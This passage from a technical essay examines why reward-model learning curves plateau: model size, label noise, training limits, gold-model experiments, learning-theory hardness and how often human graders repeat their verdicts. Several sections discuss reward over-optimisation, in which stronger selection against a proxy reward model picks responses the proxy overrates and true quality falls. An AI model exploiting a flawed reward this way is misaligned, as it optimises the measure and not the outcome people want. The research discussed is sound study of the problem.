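It is easier to recognise a model that is too small in mathematics, because problems have right answers and the limit is therefore known. In *AceMath*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained reward models at NVIDIA to recognise correct solutions. A program graded each solution by comparing its final answer with a reference answer from a language model. The full training set contained 356,000 problems with six solutions each. In the benchmark, the reward model chooses the best of eight solutions to each problem, and its score is the share of its choices that are correct.

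The team plotted learning curves for models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, each trained for a single pass through the data. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, models of all sizes improved steadily. On three harder tests (Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and the science and mathematics part of MMLU), the 14-billion and 32-billion models improved with more data, but the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion models barely did.

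The small models weren't close to the limit. The table gives scores for *AceMath*'s two final reward models, which are separate from the learning-curve models. The last column shows how often at least one of the eight solutions was correct, which is the score a perfect reward model would get.

| Test | Most common answer | 7B reward model | 72B reward model | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
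| GSM8K | 96.2% | 96.7% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| MMLU (science and maths) | 78.2% | 80.8% | 87.0% | 96.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 42.7% | 46.8% | 49.2% | 59.0% |
| Minerva Math | 41.2% | 42.0% | 45.1% | 56.2% |

On Minerva Math, the 7-billion-parameter model was hardly better than choosing the most common answer, and more than 14 points below a perfect choice. Some training labels were wrong because the program that assigned them sometimes failed to recognise a correct answer in an unusual format. But the larger models learned from the same labels, so label noise doesn't explain why the smallest models didn't improve.

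When size is the limit, the learning-curve formula needs an extra term:

error(N, D) ≈ Bayes error + c(N) + aD^(−b).

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training examples. The term c(N) is the extra error that remains even with unlimited data, because a model of that size can't represent a better predictor or training can't find one. More data shrinks only the last term, so the curve levels off at the Bayes error plus c(N). One curve isn't enough to tell how much of this remaining error comes from the graders and how much from the model.

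Repeating the data curve at several model sizes can show whether a plateau comes from the size of the model. If accuracy levels off at 64% with 1 billion parameters, 68% with 8 billion and 71% with 64 billion, the first two plateaus can't be the accuracy ceiling, because a larger model exceeded them on the same test. The third may not be the ceiling either. If all three models level off at 68%, the cause is something they have in common. That could be the graders' inconsistency, but it could also be the training data, the test or the training method.

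A model that is "too small" may lack mathematical knowledge as well as parameters. Larger models usually start with more of this knowledge, and a model that can't solve a problem may struggle to recognise a correct solution. For its learning curves, *AceMath* started from general-purpose models because they came in more sizes than the versions specialised in mathematics. A specialised small model, or one trained for several passes over the data, might have improved. The experiment shows that more data of the same kind wasn't enough for the small models under that training method.

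### Limits that larger models can share

A curve that is flat at every size can still be flat because of the learner. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that judge text about images. The researchers kept an existing model fixed and trained only a final layer that turns its internal representation into a score. That layer has 2,048 parameters in a 2-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on their main benchmark changed by at most 1.4 points when they used four times as many comparisons, trained for twice as long or used a different loss function.

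Each training comparison in this experiment paired an original image caption with a deliberately altered one. Across 540 combinations of training settings, accuracy on comparisons of this kind was always at least 99.5%, and choosing between the combinations changed the benchmark score by only 0.03 points. The final layer had almost nothing left to learn from the altered captions, regardless of how much it still had to learn about the benchmark.

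Li and colleagues also trained on 15,000 comparisons from an existing dataset, RLAIF-V. With the underlying model fixed, accuracy on the benchmark was about 50%. Training the whole model on the same comparisons raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. Someone who had only collected more data for the fixed model could have wrongly attributed its low accuracy to the labels rather than to the restriction on training.

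The form of the reward model may matter as much. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on pairs of creative texts chosen so that objective quality would not decide between them. Standard reward models, which output only a score, were right 52.7% of the time, close to chance, and versions with 27 billion parameters did worse than versions with 7 billion. Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were right 81.8% of the time. The two groups may also have had different training data, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, the high score means that inconsistent graders were not the reason the standard models failed to improve with size.

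### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different result when researchers change one part of the experiment.

| Change | Test uses other graders | Model is too small | Training stage is unfinished | Accuracy is at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the training graders' held-out verdicts | Still rising | Flat | Flat for now | Flat |
| Train larger models on the same data | Test accuracy may stay flat | Higher plateau | May improve sooner | Same plateau |
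| Continue training on new comparisons | Test accuracy may stay flat | Flat | Rises eventually | Flat |
| Train on some of the test graders' verdicts | Rises | Little gain | Little gain at first | No gain |

The easiest change is to report accuracy on held-out verdicts from the training graders alongside every outside benchmark score. Without that figure, it is hard to interpret the RewardBench scores of Shen and colleagues, which often stayed flat or fell as training data grew. If accuracy rises for the training graders but not on the benchmark, a few thousand verdicts from the benchmark's graders can show whether there is more to learn about those graders.

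*WorldPM* did something close to this by training its models further on other preference datasets. A 72-billion-parameter model trained first on forum votes and then on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons predicted 65.5% of the Arena votes, compared with 62.2% without the forum training. The forum votes had therefore taught the model something useful about Arena voters, although its curve on the subjective tests was flat before the further training. Most of the benefit was present after 5 million forum pairs, and scores on subjective tests fluctuated after that, so this is not evidence that all 15 million pairs helped.

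A comparison of model sizes is only fair if each size has suitable training settings. A large model with a poorly chosen learning rate can level off at the same point as a small one, so that a limit of the training looks like a limit of the graders. The team used one learning rate and one batch size for all its models, and reports testing alternatives on the 7-billion-parameter model. The similar subjective curves at 7 billion and 72 billion parameters are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each size had been tuned separately.

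The hardest cause of a plateau to rule out is an unfinished stage of learning. Splitting the test set by whether graders preferred the shorter or longer response can help. If accuracy is still rising on pairs where they preferred the shorter one, or if predictions are still becoming less dependent on length, the model is changing even though its average accuracy isn't. Repeating the run with a different data order shows whether a sudden improvement is reproducible. But a lack of visible change doesn't prove that the model has finished learning. On some artificial problems, such as computing the parity of hidden bits, a learner can stay at chance for a long time and then improve suddenly.

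## Experiments in which the grader is itself a model

When people are the graders, researchers see only their labels. They have to estimate how noisy the labels are, and they can't check what a perfectly consistent version of the same grader would have chosen. Some experiments avoid this by replacing people with a fixed model, called the gold reward model. It scores both responses in a comparison, and the one with the higher score is labeled as preferred. A second reward model, called the proxy, trains on these labels without seeing the scores. The gold model always gives the same response the same score, so the accuracy ceiling is 100%, and any shortfall must come from the proxy, its training data or its training method.

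Researchers can then add noise without changing the grader. One way is to flip a fixed share of the labels at random. Another is to make labels less reliable when the two gold scores are close:

P(label matches the gold ranking) = sigmoid(β × gap),

where the gap is the absolute difference between the two scores. At β = 0 every label is a coin toss, and at very large β nearly every label matches. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, used six values of β, which made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. They then measured gold reward, meaning the score that the gold model gives to the responses a proxy selects. The harm from noise depended on the learner. Proxies trained with the standard Bradley-Terry loss did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but they lost more as errors increased than proxies trained to classify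 each response separately as a winner or a loser.

### The original design

This design comes from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier project as the grader. This gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons without noise, and they held out 10% of these from training. The proxy reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

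With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Log loss on held-out comparisons was 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold reward unchanged, so the improvement came from new comparisons rather than longer training. Larger proxies generally improved faster after this threshold but didn't reach it much earlier, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results. A learning curve that ended at 2,000 comparisons would have been almost flat and just above chance, even though the grader was perfectly consistent.

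The team also studied what happens when a proxy picks the best of n responses. As n grows, the gold reward of the chosen response first rises and then falls, because the proxy increasingly selects responses that it overrates. This is called over-optimisation. The results fit

gold reward = d(α − γd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selection moves the responses from the assistant's original distribution. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2γ). The team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000 well. Both α and γ changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for how much.

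Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They made one dataset with clean labels and one with 25% of the labels wrong. The proxies reached between 60% and 75% validation accuracy. Reward models often predict human judgments about as well, but with clean labels 100% accuracy was possible here. Accuracy in this range therefore doesn't show that a grader is inconsistent, because small proxies can score this low even when the grader is perfectly consistent.

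### How gold reward grows with data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found the missing rule for data. Their gold model is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, generated 600 responses to each with another Qwen3 model, and paired the responses to get 300 comparisons per prompt. They then trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 (from two prompts) to 300,000 (from all 1,000).

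To test each proxy, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For values of N up to 8,192, they selected the response that the proxy scored highest out of N, then averaged the gold rewards of the selected responses. They recorded the highest average across all values of N. This is a best case, since a developer without the gold scores wouldn't know which N to choose.

The highest gold reward closely followed

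a + b√(log M),

where a and b are fitted constants. With clean labels, R², the share of the variation that the formula explains, was between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three proxy sizes. It was about the same when the team replaced best-of-N with a softer rule that favours high-scoring responses without always taking the top one. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to √M explained only 80% of the variation, and growth proportional to M only 57%.

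A straight line in log M did almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest proxy. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because the gain per doubling under √(log M) shrinks by only about a quarter over the nine doublings from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies when labels were clean. With noisy labels, the straight line fitted about as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy. The data are therefore stronger evidence of slow growth without a plateau up to 300,000 comparisons than of the square-root formula.

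Each increase in M also added new prompts rather than more responses to existing ones. Adding comparisons on the same few prompts might have produced a flatter curve, as happened when Hou and colleagues added more solutions to existing mathematics questions.

### Why the growth is so slow

Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a simple model in which the gold scores of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each response suits a new prompt with probability p. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so picking one of the others gives an average score of μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the new prompt, and the best possible strategy is to pick the highest-scoring of these.

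The highest of k normal draws rises very slowly with k. On average it is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. To turn this into a bound, let Z be the amount by which the best suitable response exceeds μ, or zero if none does. For any t > 0, the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2), because e^(tZ) can't exceed 1 plus the sum of the corresponding terms for each suitable response. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

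average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). No method of learning from M comparisons can gain more than this.

A simple method that comes close is to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which takes at most M comparisons. With clean labels, this gives a complete ranking, and picking the top suitable response gains about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))) when M is large. Since log √M is half of log M, the two bounds differ by a factor of about √2. With noisy labels, the method ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win. Each response takes part in about √(2M) comparisons, so the errors average out as M grows. The expected loss from picking the wrong response then shrinks to zero, so in this model noise delays the growth in the gain but doesn't cap it.

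The KL divergence K that a developer allows sets a separate limit on the gain from optimisation, which can't exceed σ√(2K) however much data there is. This matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues measured, which was roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence.

The close fit supports the formula more than the explanation. In the simple model, scores are independent, so learning about one response never helps with another. But the real proxies ranked responses to prompts that weren't in their training data, which they could do only by generalising. The gold scores weren't exactly normal either. For four prompts that the team examined, low scores extended further from the average than high ones.

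### A noisy grader that models can still learn

In the noisy version of the experiment, the team drew each label from the Bradley-Terry probabilities implied by the gold scores. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the clean ones, so even a perfect copy of the gold model would reach only 66.4% accuracy on the noisy labels.

The grader would look unpromising to someone who saw only these labels. If the team had drawn the labels twice, the two sets would have matched on 55% to 66% of comparisons, by the inequality that links agreement to the ceiling. That is less than the 72% agreement among OpenAI's summarisation contractors. A proxy that levelled off at 64% would seem to have learned little, although it would be within about two points of the ceiling.

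But the gold reward of proxies trained on the noisy labels kept rising with M. The √(log M) formula fitted slightly less well, with an R² of about 0.95 to 0.96. Aouad and colleagues attribute this to needing more comparisons before the noise averages out. Models can therefore learn a grader even when measured accuracy is low.

The type of noise helps to explain this. When two responses' gold scores differ by 0.2, the label matches the gold ranking only 55% of the time, but when they differ by 3, it matches 95% of the time. Most wrong labels are therefore on comparisons where the worse response is only slightly worse. Flipping labels at random would mislabel clear cases as often as close ones.

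*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that replacing half of the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. When all the training labels were arbitrary, accuracy was 53.2%. The RewardBench labels stayed clean throughout.

Noise from human graders may be harder to handle than simulated noise. Pan and colleagues point out that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Bradley-Terry noise partly imitates this, because it is greatest when responses are close in quality. It doesn't imitate mistakes that most graders share, and with human graders there is no gold score to reveal those mistakes.

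### Noise and over-optimisation

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simulated grader would cause the same training problems as human graders. They collected labels from people, from a single GPT-4 prompt, and from a pool of 13 simulated graders based on three OpenAI models. For training, they replaced half of the pool's labels with coin tosses, which flipped about 25% of all its labels.

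When the reward model was trained on human labels, the team saw over-optimisation: as they optimised assistants harder against it, people's preference for the responses rose and then fell. Labels from the noisy pool produced the same pattern. Labels from the single GPT-4 prompt led to steady improvement over the whole range tested, even though GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did (65% against 66%).

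The team removed one ingredient at a time and found that the noise mattered most. The pool of 13 graders without flips produced no over-optimisation, while a single GPT-4 prompt with flips appeared to produce some. They chose a flip rate of 25% because it was the lowest of those they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%) that produced over-optimisation, so the match with human data is partly a result of tuning.

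Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation with clean labels, so random noise isn't necessary for it. Their proxies were smaller, and they selected from up to 60,000 responses, while Dubois and colleagues stopped at 1,024. Either noisy labels or a weak proxy can apparently cause over-optimisation. Over-optimisation with human labels is not evidence that people have some quality that models can't learn, because flipping a model's labels can produce the same pattern.

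### Whether a gold model is too easy to learn

The main objection to these experiments is that a gold model resembles the proxies trained on its labels. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both, and warned that their results might not transfer to real settings because of "substantial correlation between RMs" (reward models). The newer experiment partly addresses this by using a Llama model as the grader and Qwen3 models as the proxies. But both families were trained on large amounts of similar text, so they may still detect and miss many of the same things.

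A gold model and its proxy also give every response a single score, so some set of scores reproduces every clean label. Human graders may have circular preferences, which no set of scores can reproduce. They may also look up a fact or draw on experience that neither response mentions.

Making the gold model much larger than the proxies doesn't remove the problem. Coste and colleagues explain that researchers choose a large gold model to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a neural network of limited size to capture. A 70-billion-parameter grader does test whether a small model can learn from a bigger one. But gold models are generally reward models trained on human comparisons, so they contain only what that training picked up. If people also respond to something that reward models can't learn, the gold model lacks it, and no experiment that uses it as the grader could reveal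 the gap.

Other evidence suggests that model graders aren't always easy to learn. Coste and colleagues' proxies were far from perfect even with clean labels, and the small model in Raychev and colleagues' study matched its larger grader far less often with one training method than with another. Dubois and colleagues say that a grader with little variability is very easy to emulate. But researchers can add variability, and the noisy version of the 70-billion-parameter experiment still showed steady gains. Reward models can also tolerate noise in human labels. In the label-flipping test by Shen and colleagues, they kept 93% to 95% of their peak accuracy on UltraFeedback, whose grader is a model, and 92% to 95% on human votes from Chatbot Arena.

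Learning to predict a model grader well is not the same as learning to predict people. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash relabel comparisons that Arena users had already judged. Reward models trained on 110,000 of Gemini's labels predicted held-out human preferences worse than ones trained on 45,000 human labels, and mixing the two sets was no better than the human labels alone. The mixture did best only after Driss and colleagues used a small set of human verdicts to learn how much weight to give each training example. *AlpacaFarm* reports a similar result. In tests with human judges, an assistant trained on human labels beat a reference model 55% of the time, compared with 50% for one trained on GPT-4's more consistent labels.

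The gold-model experiments are therefore strong evidence that existing methods can learn graders whose verdicts come from a stable score that a language model can compute, even when a third of the labels are wrong. They do not show whether people are graders of this kind, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Such a test need not be very expensive. Dubois and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons, and at that rate 300,000 would cost about $90,000, although long Arena responses would take longer to judge. People would also have to compare the responses that each proxy selects, because there would be no gold scores.

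## Graders beyond practical learners and the curves they would produce

Gold-model experiments use graders whose verdicts another language model can compute. At the opposite extreme, learning theorists have studied rules that always give the same answer to the same question and take a fraction of a second to apply, but that no known efficient learner can predict from examples. If a human grader followed such a rule on some comparisons, a reward model's accuracy would level off below the ceiling, and its learning curve would look like one from an inconsistent grader.

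### What worst-case hardness says

The standard definition of learnability in theory is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It starts with a class of functions, each of which gives every input one of two labels. An adversary picks a function f from the class and a distribution D over inputs. The learner receives random inputs from D with their labels under f, and outputs a predictor h. It learns the class if, for every f and every D,

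P(error(h) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where error(h) is the share of new inputs from D on which h and f differ, and the user may set ε and δ as small as they like. The learner is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input, 1/ε and 1/δ. For a reward model, the input is a comparison, f is the grader's rule, and 1 − error(h) is the held-out accuracy against a grader who never slips.

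The number of examples is seldom the obstacle. A predictor that errs on more than a share ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If the class contains N functions, the chance that any bad one fits all the examples is at most Ne^(−εm). This is no more than δ once

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose a grader's rule could be written in 1,000 bits, so N is 2^1000. About 14,000 comparisons would then be enough for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence, provided the learner could search through all 2^1000 rules for one that fits.

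Pseudorandom functions show how hard that search can be. A secret key of perhaps 128 bits picks one function from a large family, and anyone with the key can compute that function quickly. Without the key, no efficient procedure can tell the function's outputs from coin tosses, even after seeing many of them. A learner that predicted new outputs correctly 51% of the time could tell them apart, so no efficient learner can do even that. Cryptographers believe that these functions exist. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* that their existence directly implies that some learning problems are computationally hard.

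This kind of result means that every efficient learner fails on some function in the class. No single function in the class is hard by itself, because for any fixed f, a trivial learner can ignore the examples and output f. Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn because the learner starts without the key. A reward model starts from a language model trained on a huge amount of human writing about what people like and why, so it may already have much of the "key" to an ordinary grader.

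PAC learning also requires success on every distribution, whereas a reward model only needs to handle the comparisons it is given. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, make a similar point about computation. They think even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems. If a system seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold did with protein structures, they suspect it has learned something about the cases that occur in nature. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that critics often say hardness results like theirs don't reflect practical difficulty, but they defend such results as a guide to which assumptions make learning feasible.

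People have limited brains and little time, but that doesn't guarantee that their verdicts can be learned. These limits restrict how much work a grader can do to apply a rule, but we can infer little from them about how much work it takes to discover the rule from its results. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) found that most problems posed by ethical theories are intractable if the solution has to be optimal. In its introductory example, a salad bar with 30 ingredients allows over a billion salads, and imagining each for one second would take about 34 years. A grader who reaches a verdict in two minutes can't be doing anything like that and must be using some shortcut. That shortcut could still be hard to learn, as a pseudorandom function is even though it is quick to compute.

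### Ten bits out of a thousand

Sparse parity is a simple problem that separates these two kinds of work. The input is a string of n random bits, of which only k matter, and the label indicates whether the number of ones among those k is odd or even. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, the corresponding grader would check a thousand yes-or-no properties of a comparison and prefer response A whenever an odd number of ten particular properties were present.

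There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 bits out of 1,000, which is roughly 2^78. A wrong choice predicts each label correctly with probability one half, so each example rules out about half of the wrong choices that remain. After 78 examples, about one wrong choice is left on average. After 88, the chance that any is left is below one in a thousand.

Finding the right set of bits is much harder, because a set that contains nine of the ten correct bits still predicts only 50% of the labels, so finding some of them doesn't improve accuracy. A reward model can usually improve gradually, gaining some accuracy from length, then some more from relevance, and so on. This is one reason to doubt that human graders resemble sparse parity in most of their judgments.

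In the statistical-query model, a learner asks for averages, such as how often the seventh bit matches the label, instead of seeing individual examples. Each answer may be wrong by up to τ. For any one query, the squared correlations with all the possible parities add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ. The answer may be the same whichever of the other parities is the true one, so each query rules out at most about 1/τ² parities. With τ = 0.01, that is 10,000 parities per query, and the search takes about 2.6 × 10^19 queries, or more than 800 years at a billion queries a second.

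*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the general bound for T queries as T/τ² ≥ Ω(n^k). Here n^k is 10^30, but the Ω notation omits a factor that depends on k. Since only 2.6 × 10^23 sets exist, that number is a better guide to how much work learning takes. The bound matters for reward models because neural networks learn from gradients averaged over batches of examples, and unless those averages are extremely precise, gradient descent is essentially a statistical-query method.

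A learner that looks at individual examples can do far better. Each example gives one linear equation about which bits matter, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, can solve for all 1,000 unknowns from slightly more than 1,000 examples. This takes roughly a billion elementary steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Whether a grader is hard to learn therefore depends on the kind of learner.

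Occasional mistakes by the grader would remove this advantage, because a few wrong labels make the equations contradict one another and elimination fails. According to Barak and colleagues, researchers believe that noisy sparse parity takes on the order of n^k steps (up to a constant factor in the exponent) even when very few labels are wrong, and several cryptographic schemes depend on this assumption. Noise can therefore make an easily learned grader hard to learn, in addition to lowering the accuracy ceiling or increasing the amount of data needed.

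Lechner and colleagues prove a related result for debate, a proposed training method in which two models argue about an answer and a judge decides what the arguments prove. The learner sees only the judge's decisions. For every constant d above 1, there are problems that the best learner can learn after d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge errs k times on these problems, every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels add little more than k mistakes.

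### Progress behind a flat curve

Barak and colleagues trained neural networks on small parity problems with up to 30 bits, of which two to four mattered. They tried 15 network designs, and each one reached 100% accuracy on every problem in at least a fifth of its runs, given a suitable learning rate. For most designs, error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly to zero. Each training step used new examples, so a plot of error against the amount of data would have the same shape. They also proved that an idealised network's error stays at or above 49% for almost all of the time before it converges, and that this share of the time approaches 100% as the number of bits grows.

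The networks succeeded by following the gradient, which differs slightly between the bits that matter and the bits that don't. Training amplifies this difference step by step, long before the network's predictions are better than guessing. If the networks had been searching at random, some of the million runs would have succeeded early, but none did. The time to success depended mostly on the network's initial weights and hardly at all on which examples it received.

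This progress can be measured without knowing which bits matter. The largest change in any weight since the start of training rose during the flat stretch, and it followed a different course when the labels were pure noise. A similar measurement would be much harder to interpret in a large reward model, because its weights change for many reasons at once.

In other runs, the team reused a fixed set of examples, and some networks fitted them perfectly long before their accuracy on new examples rose, a pattern known as grokking. A learning curve that plots held-out accuracy against dataset size can therefore depend on when the researchers stopped training. A flat curve might have risen with more training on the same comparisons.

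A flat curve therefore can't prove that a grader is unlearnable, but the possibility of a later jump shouldn't count for much without other evidence. The number of steps before the jump grew roughly as a power of n that increased with k, and the trend got worse on larger problems. With 1,000 bits and ten that matter, the jump would come far too late to observe. Since "learnable in practice" refers to existing methods and an affordable cost, a long flat stretch well below the ceiling is evidence that the method in use can't learn the grader, but it is weaker evidence about methods nobody has tried.

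### Two graders with the same curve

Suppose two graders, X and Y, judge comparisons from the same distribution. On 80% of them, both graders follow easy features, such as whether a response answers the question. On the other 20%, X tosses a coin, while Y follows a fixed rule that is as hard to learn as a pseudorandom function. A reward model trained on either grader's verdicts learns the easy features and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy levels off at

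0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

The two log-loss curves are also the same. A well-calibrated model gives each response a 50% chance on the difficult comparisons, which leaves a loss of 0.2 × 0.69, or about 0.14, for both graders. If Y's rule is pseudorandom, no efficient analysis can tell Y's verdicts from X's, as long as each grader sees each comparison only once.

Showing the graders the same comparisons again distinguishes X from Y. X repeats all the easy verdicts and half of the others, for a repeat consistency of 90%, while Y repeats every verdict. The reward model has reached X's accuracy ceiling but is ten points below Y's, so premise 2 of the argument for learnability holds for X but not for Y. The test needs few comparisons, since the chance that X would repeat 50 verdicts out of 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

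Real graders make mistakes even when they follow a rule. Suppose Y reverses 5% of all verdicts at random. Y's repeat consistency falls to 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, which is almost the same as X's. The reward model's accuracy also falls, to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. The highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting a grader's verdicts is never below the grader's repeat consistency, so this model must be at least 4.5 points short of its ceiling. The true shortfall is nine points, because the ceiling is 95%. The gap between repeat consistency and held-out accuracy on the same comparisons therefore matters more than either figure alone.

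With a third or fourth verdict on each comparison, researchers can run a sharper test by measuring the reward model's accuracy only on comparisons where the grader gave the same verdict every time. For the original X, requiring two identical verdicts removes half of the coin tosses, and accuracy on the remaining comparisons is 94%. Accuracy rises to 97% with three identical verdicts and 99% with five. For the original Y, it stays at 90% regardless of the number of verdicts, because this requirement never removes the difficult comparisons.

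### The signature of a hard grader

A gap between repeat consistency and accuracy has several ordinary causes. It would be evidence of a hard-to-learn grader if it persisted when researchers added training data, used larger models, switched to a different model family and gave the model everything the grader saw. The table shows what to expect from each cause of a plateau.

| Cause of the plateau | Same grader asked again | Larger model or different family | What raises accuracy |
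|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Often changes the verdict | No gain | Nothing, on single verdicts |
| Missing information | Usually repeats it | Little or no gain | Giving the model the missing context or the grader's identity |
| Model too small | Usually repeats it | Higher plateau | More parameters or a better starting model |
| Test uses other graders | Usually repeats it | Test accuracy may stay flat | Training on the test graders' verdicts |
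| Genuinely hard rule | Usually repeats it | No gain | None of these changes, but possibly the grader's reasoning steps |

A plateau can have several of these causes at once. For example, if a grader chooses at random on some comparisons and follows a rule that is hard to learn on others, repeat consistency will be moderate and the model's accuracy will be even lower.

Missing information is the hardest cause to distinguish from a rule that is difficult to learn. Researchers can give a reward model the full conversation, the instructions and the grader's earlier verdicts, but not everything the grader knows. If a verdict depends on something the grader read last year, any model may be unable to predict it, even if the rule behind it is simple. Experiments in which the grader sees only a short, self-contained comparison and has no personal stake in it would reduce this problem, but they would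 test a less realistic kind of judgment.

High repeat consistency can also be misleading. A grader may remember the first verdict, or may always prefer the response on the left. Waiting several days before repeating the comparison and swapping the order of the responses corrects for much of this.

Poor results from several model families are not conclusive evidence that graders are hard to learn, because the models often have similar origins. Two dozen reward models did poorly on Chatbot Arena votes before a newer one did much better. Someone who had found the Arena voters to be highly consistent might have wrongly concluded from the earlier models that the voters were hard to learn. Any finding that graders are hard to learn is provisional, because it only covers the methods that exist at the time.

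### How often graders repeat their verdicts

Few studies measure how consistently people repeat their own judgments of AI outputs. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often people repeated their own labels. More than half of these were about machine translation, and 15 didn't give enough information to determine the time between labels. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used preference datasets can't fill the gap because they rarely include two judgments of the same output by the same person.

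The largest set of repeats comes from the 2016 evaluation by WMT, an annual machine translation conference. In 6,712 cases across 12 language pairs, a judge saw the same two translations again and gave the same verdict about 67% of the time, counting a tie as a third possible verdict. The rate ranged from 57% for English to Turkish to 79% for English to Finnish. Two different judges gave the same verdict about 57% of the time. Judges were more consistent with themselves than with one another in every language pair, which suggests that some of their disagreement came from stable differences between them.

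A smaller translation study links consistency to learning. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 14 students compare 400 pairs of translations, 100 of them twice. On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the students averaged 0.51 with themselves and 0.24 with one another. Another 16 students rated the same translations one at a time on a five-point scale and scored 0.40 with themselves. After the researchers adjusted for how generous each of these students was, they scored 0.28 with one another.

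Models trained on the adjusted ratings tracked an independent measure of translation quality better than models trained on the comparisons did. So the labels that were easier to learn from were the ones different people agreed on more, even though individuals had repeated them less reliably. But the difference in self-consistency was not statistically significant, and the quality measure was not the students' own verdicts.

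Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people label 200 texts that were not AI outputs, on tasks such as detecting offensive language, and then label them again two weeks later. The labellers repeated 74% of their own labels and agreed with one another on 67%. The texts were difficult, chosen because earlier labellers had disagreed about them. The researchers expected that comparing the two rates for each text would show whether it was ambiguous or a matter of taste, but experts' opinions about which texts were which didn't match the pattern, and the experts also disagreed a great deal with one another. This suggests that reading a comparison and guessing why people disagree about it is a poor substitute for asking them again.

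Abercrombie and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which consistency fell as the delay between repeats grew. The delays ranged from minutes to days in one study and lasted weeks in the other. Repeating items within a single session may therefore make a grader's verdicts look more stable than they are.

Recent studies of AI responses are mostly small:

- In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity.
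- Raters in *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) compared sets of causal links extracted from texts and were 90.5% consistent. They had specific written rules for choosing a winner, which probably helped.
- Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in the PRISM dataset in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In about 80% of them, the scores differed by less than 15 points out of 100. But one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

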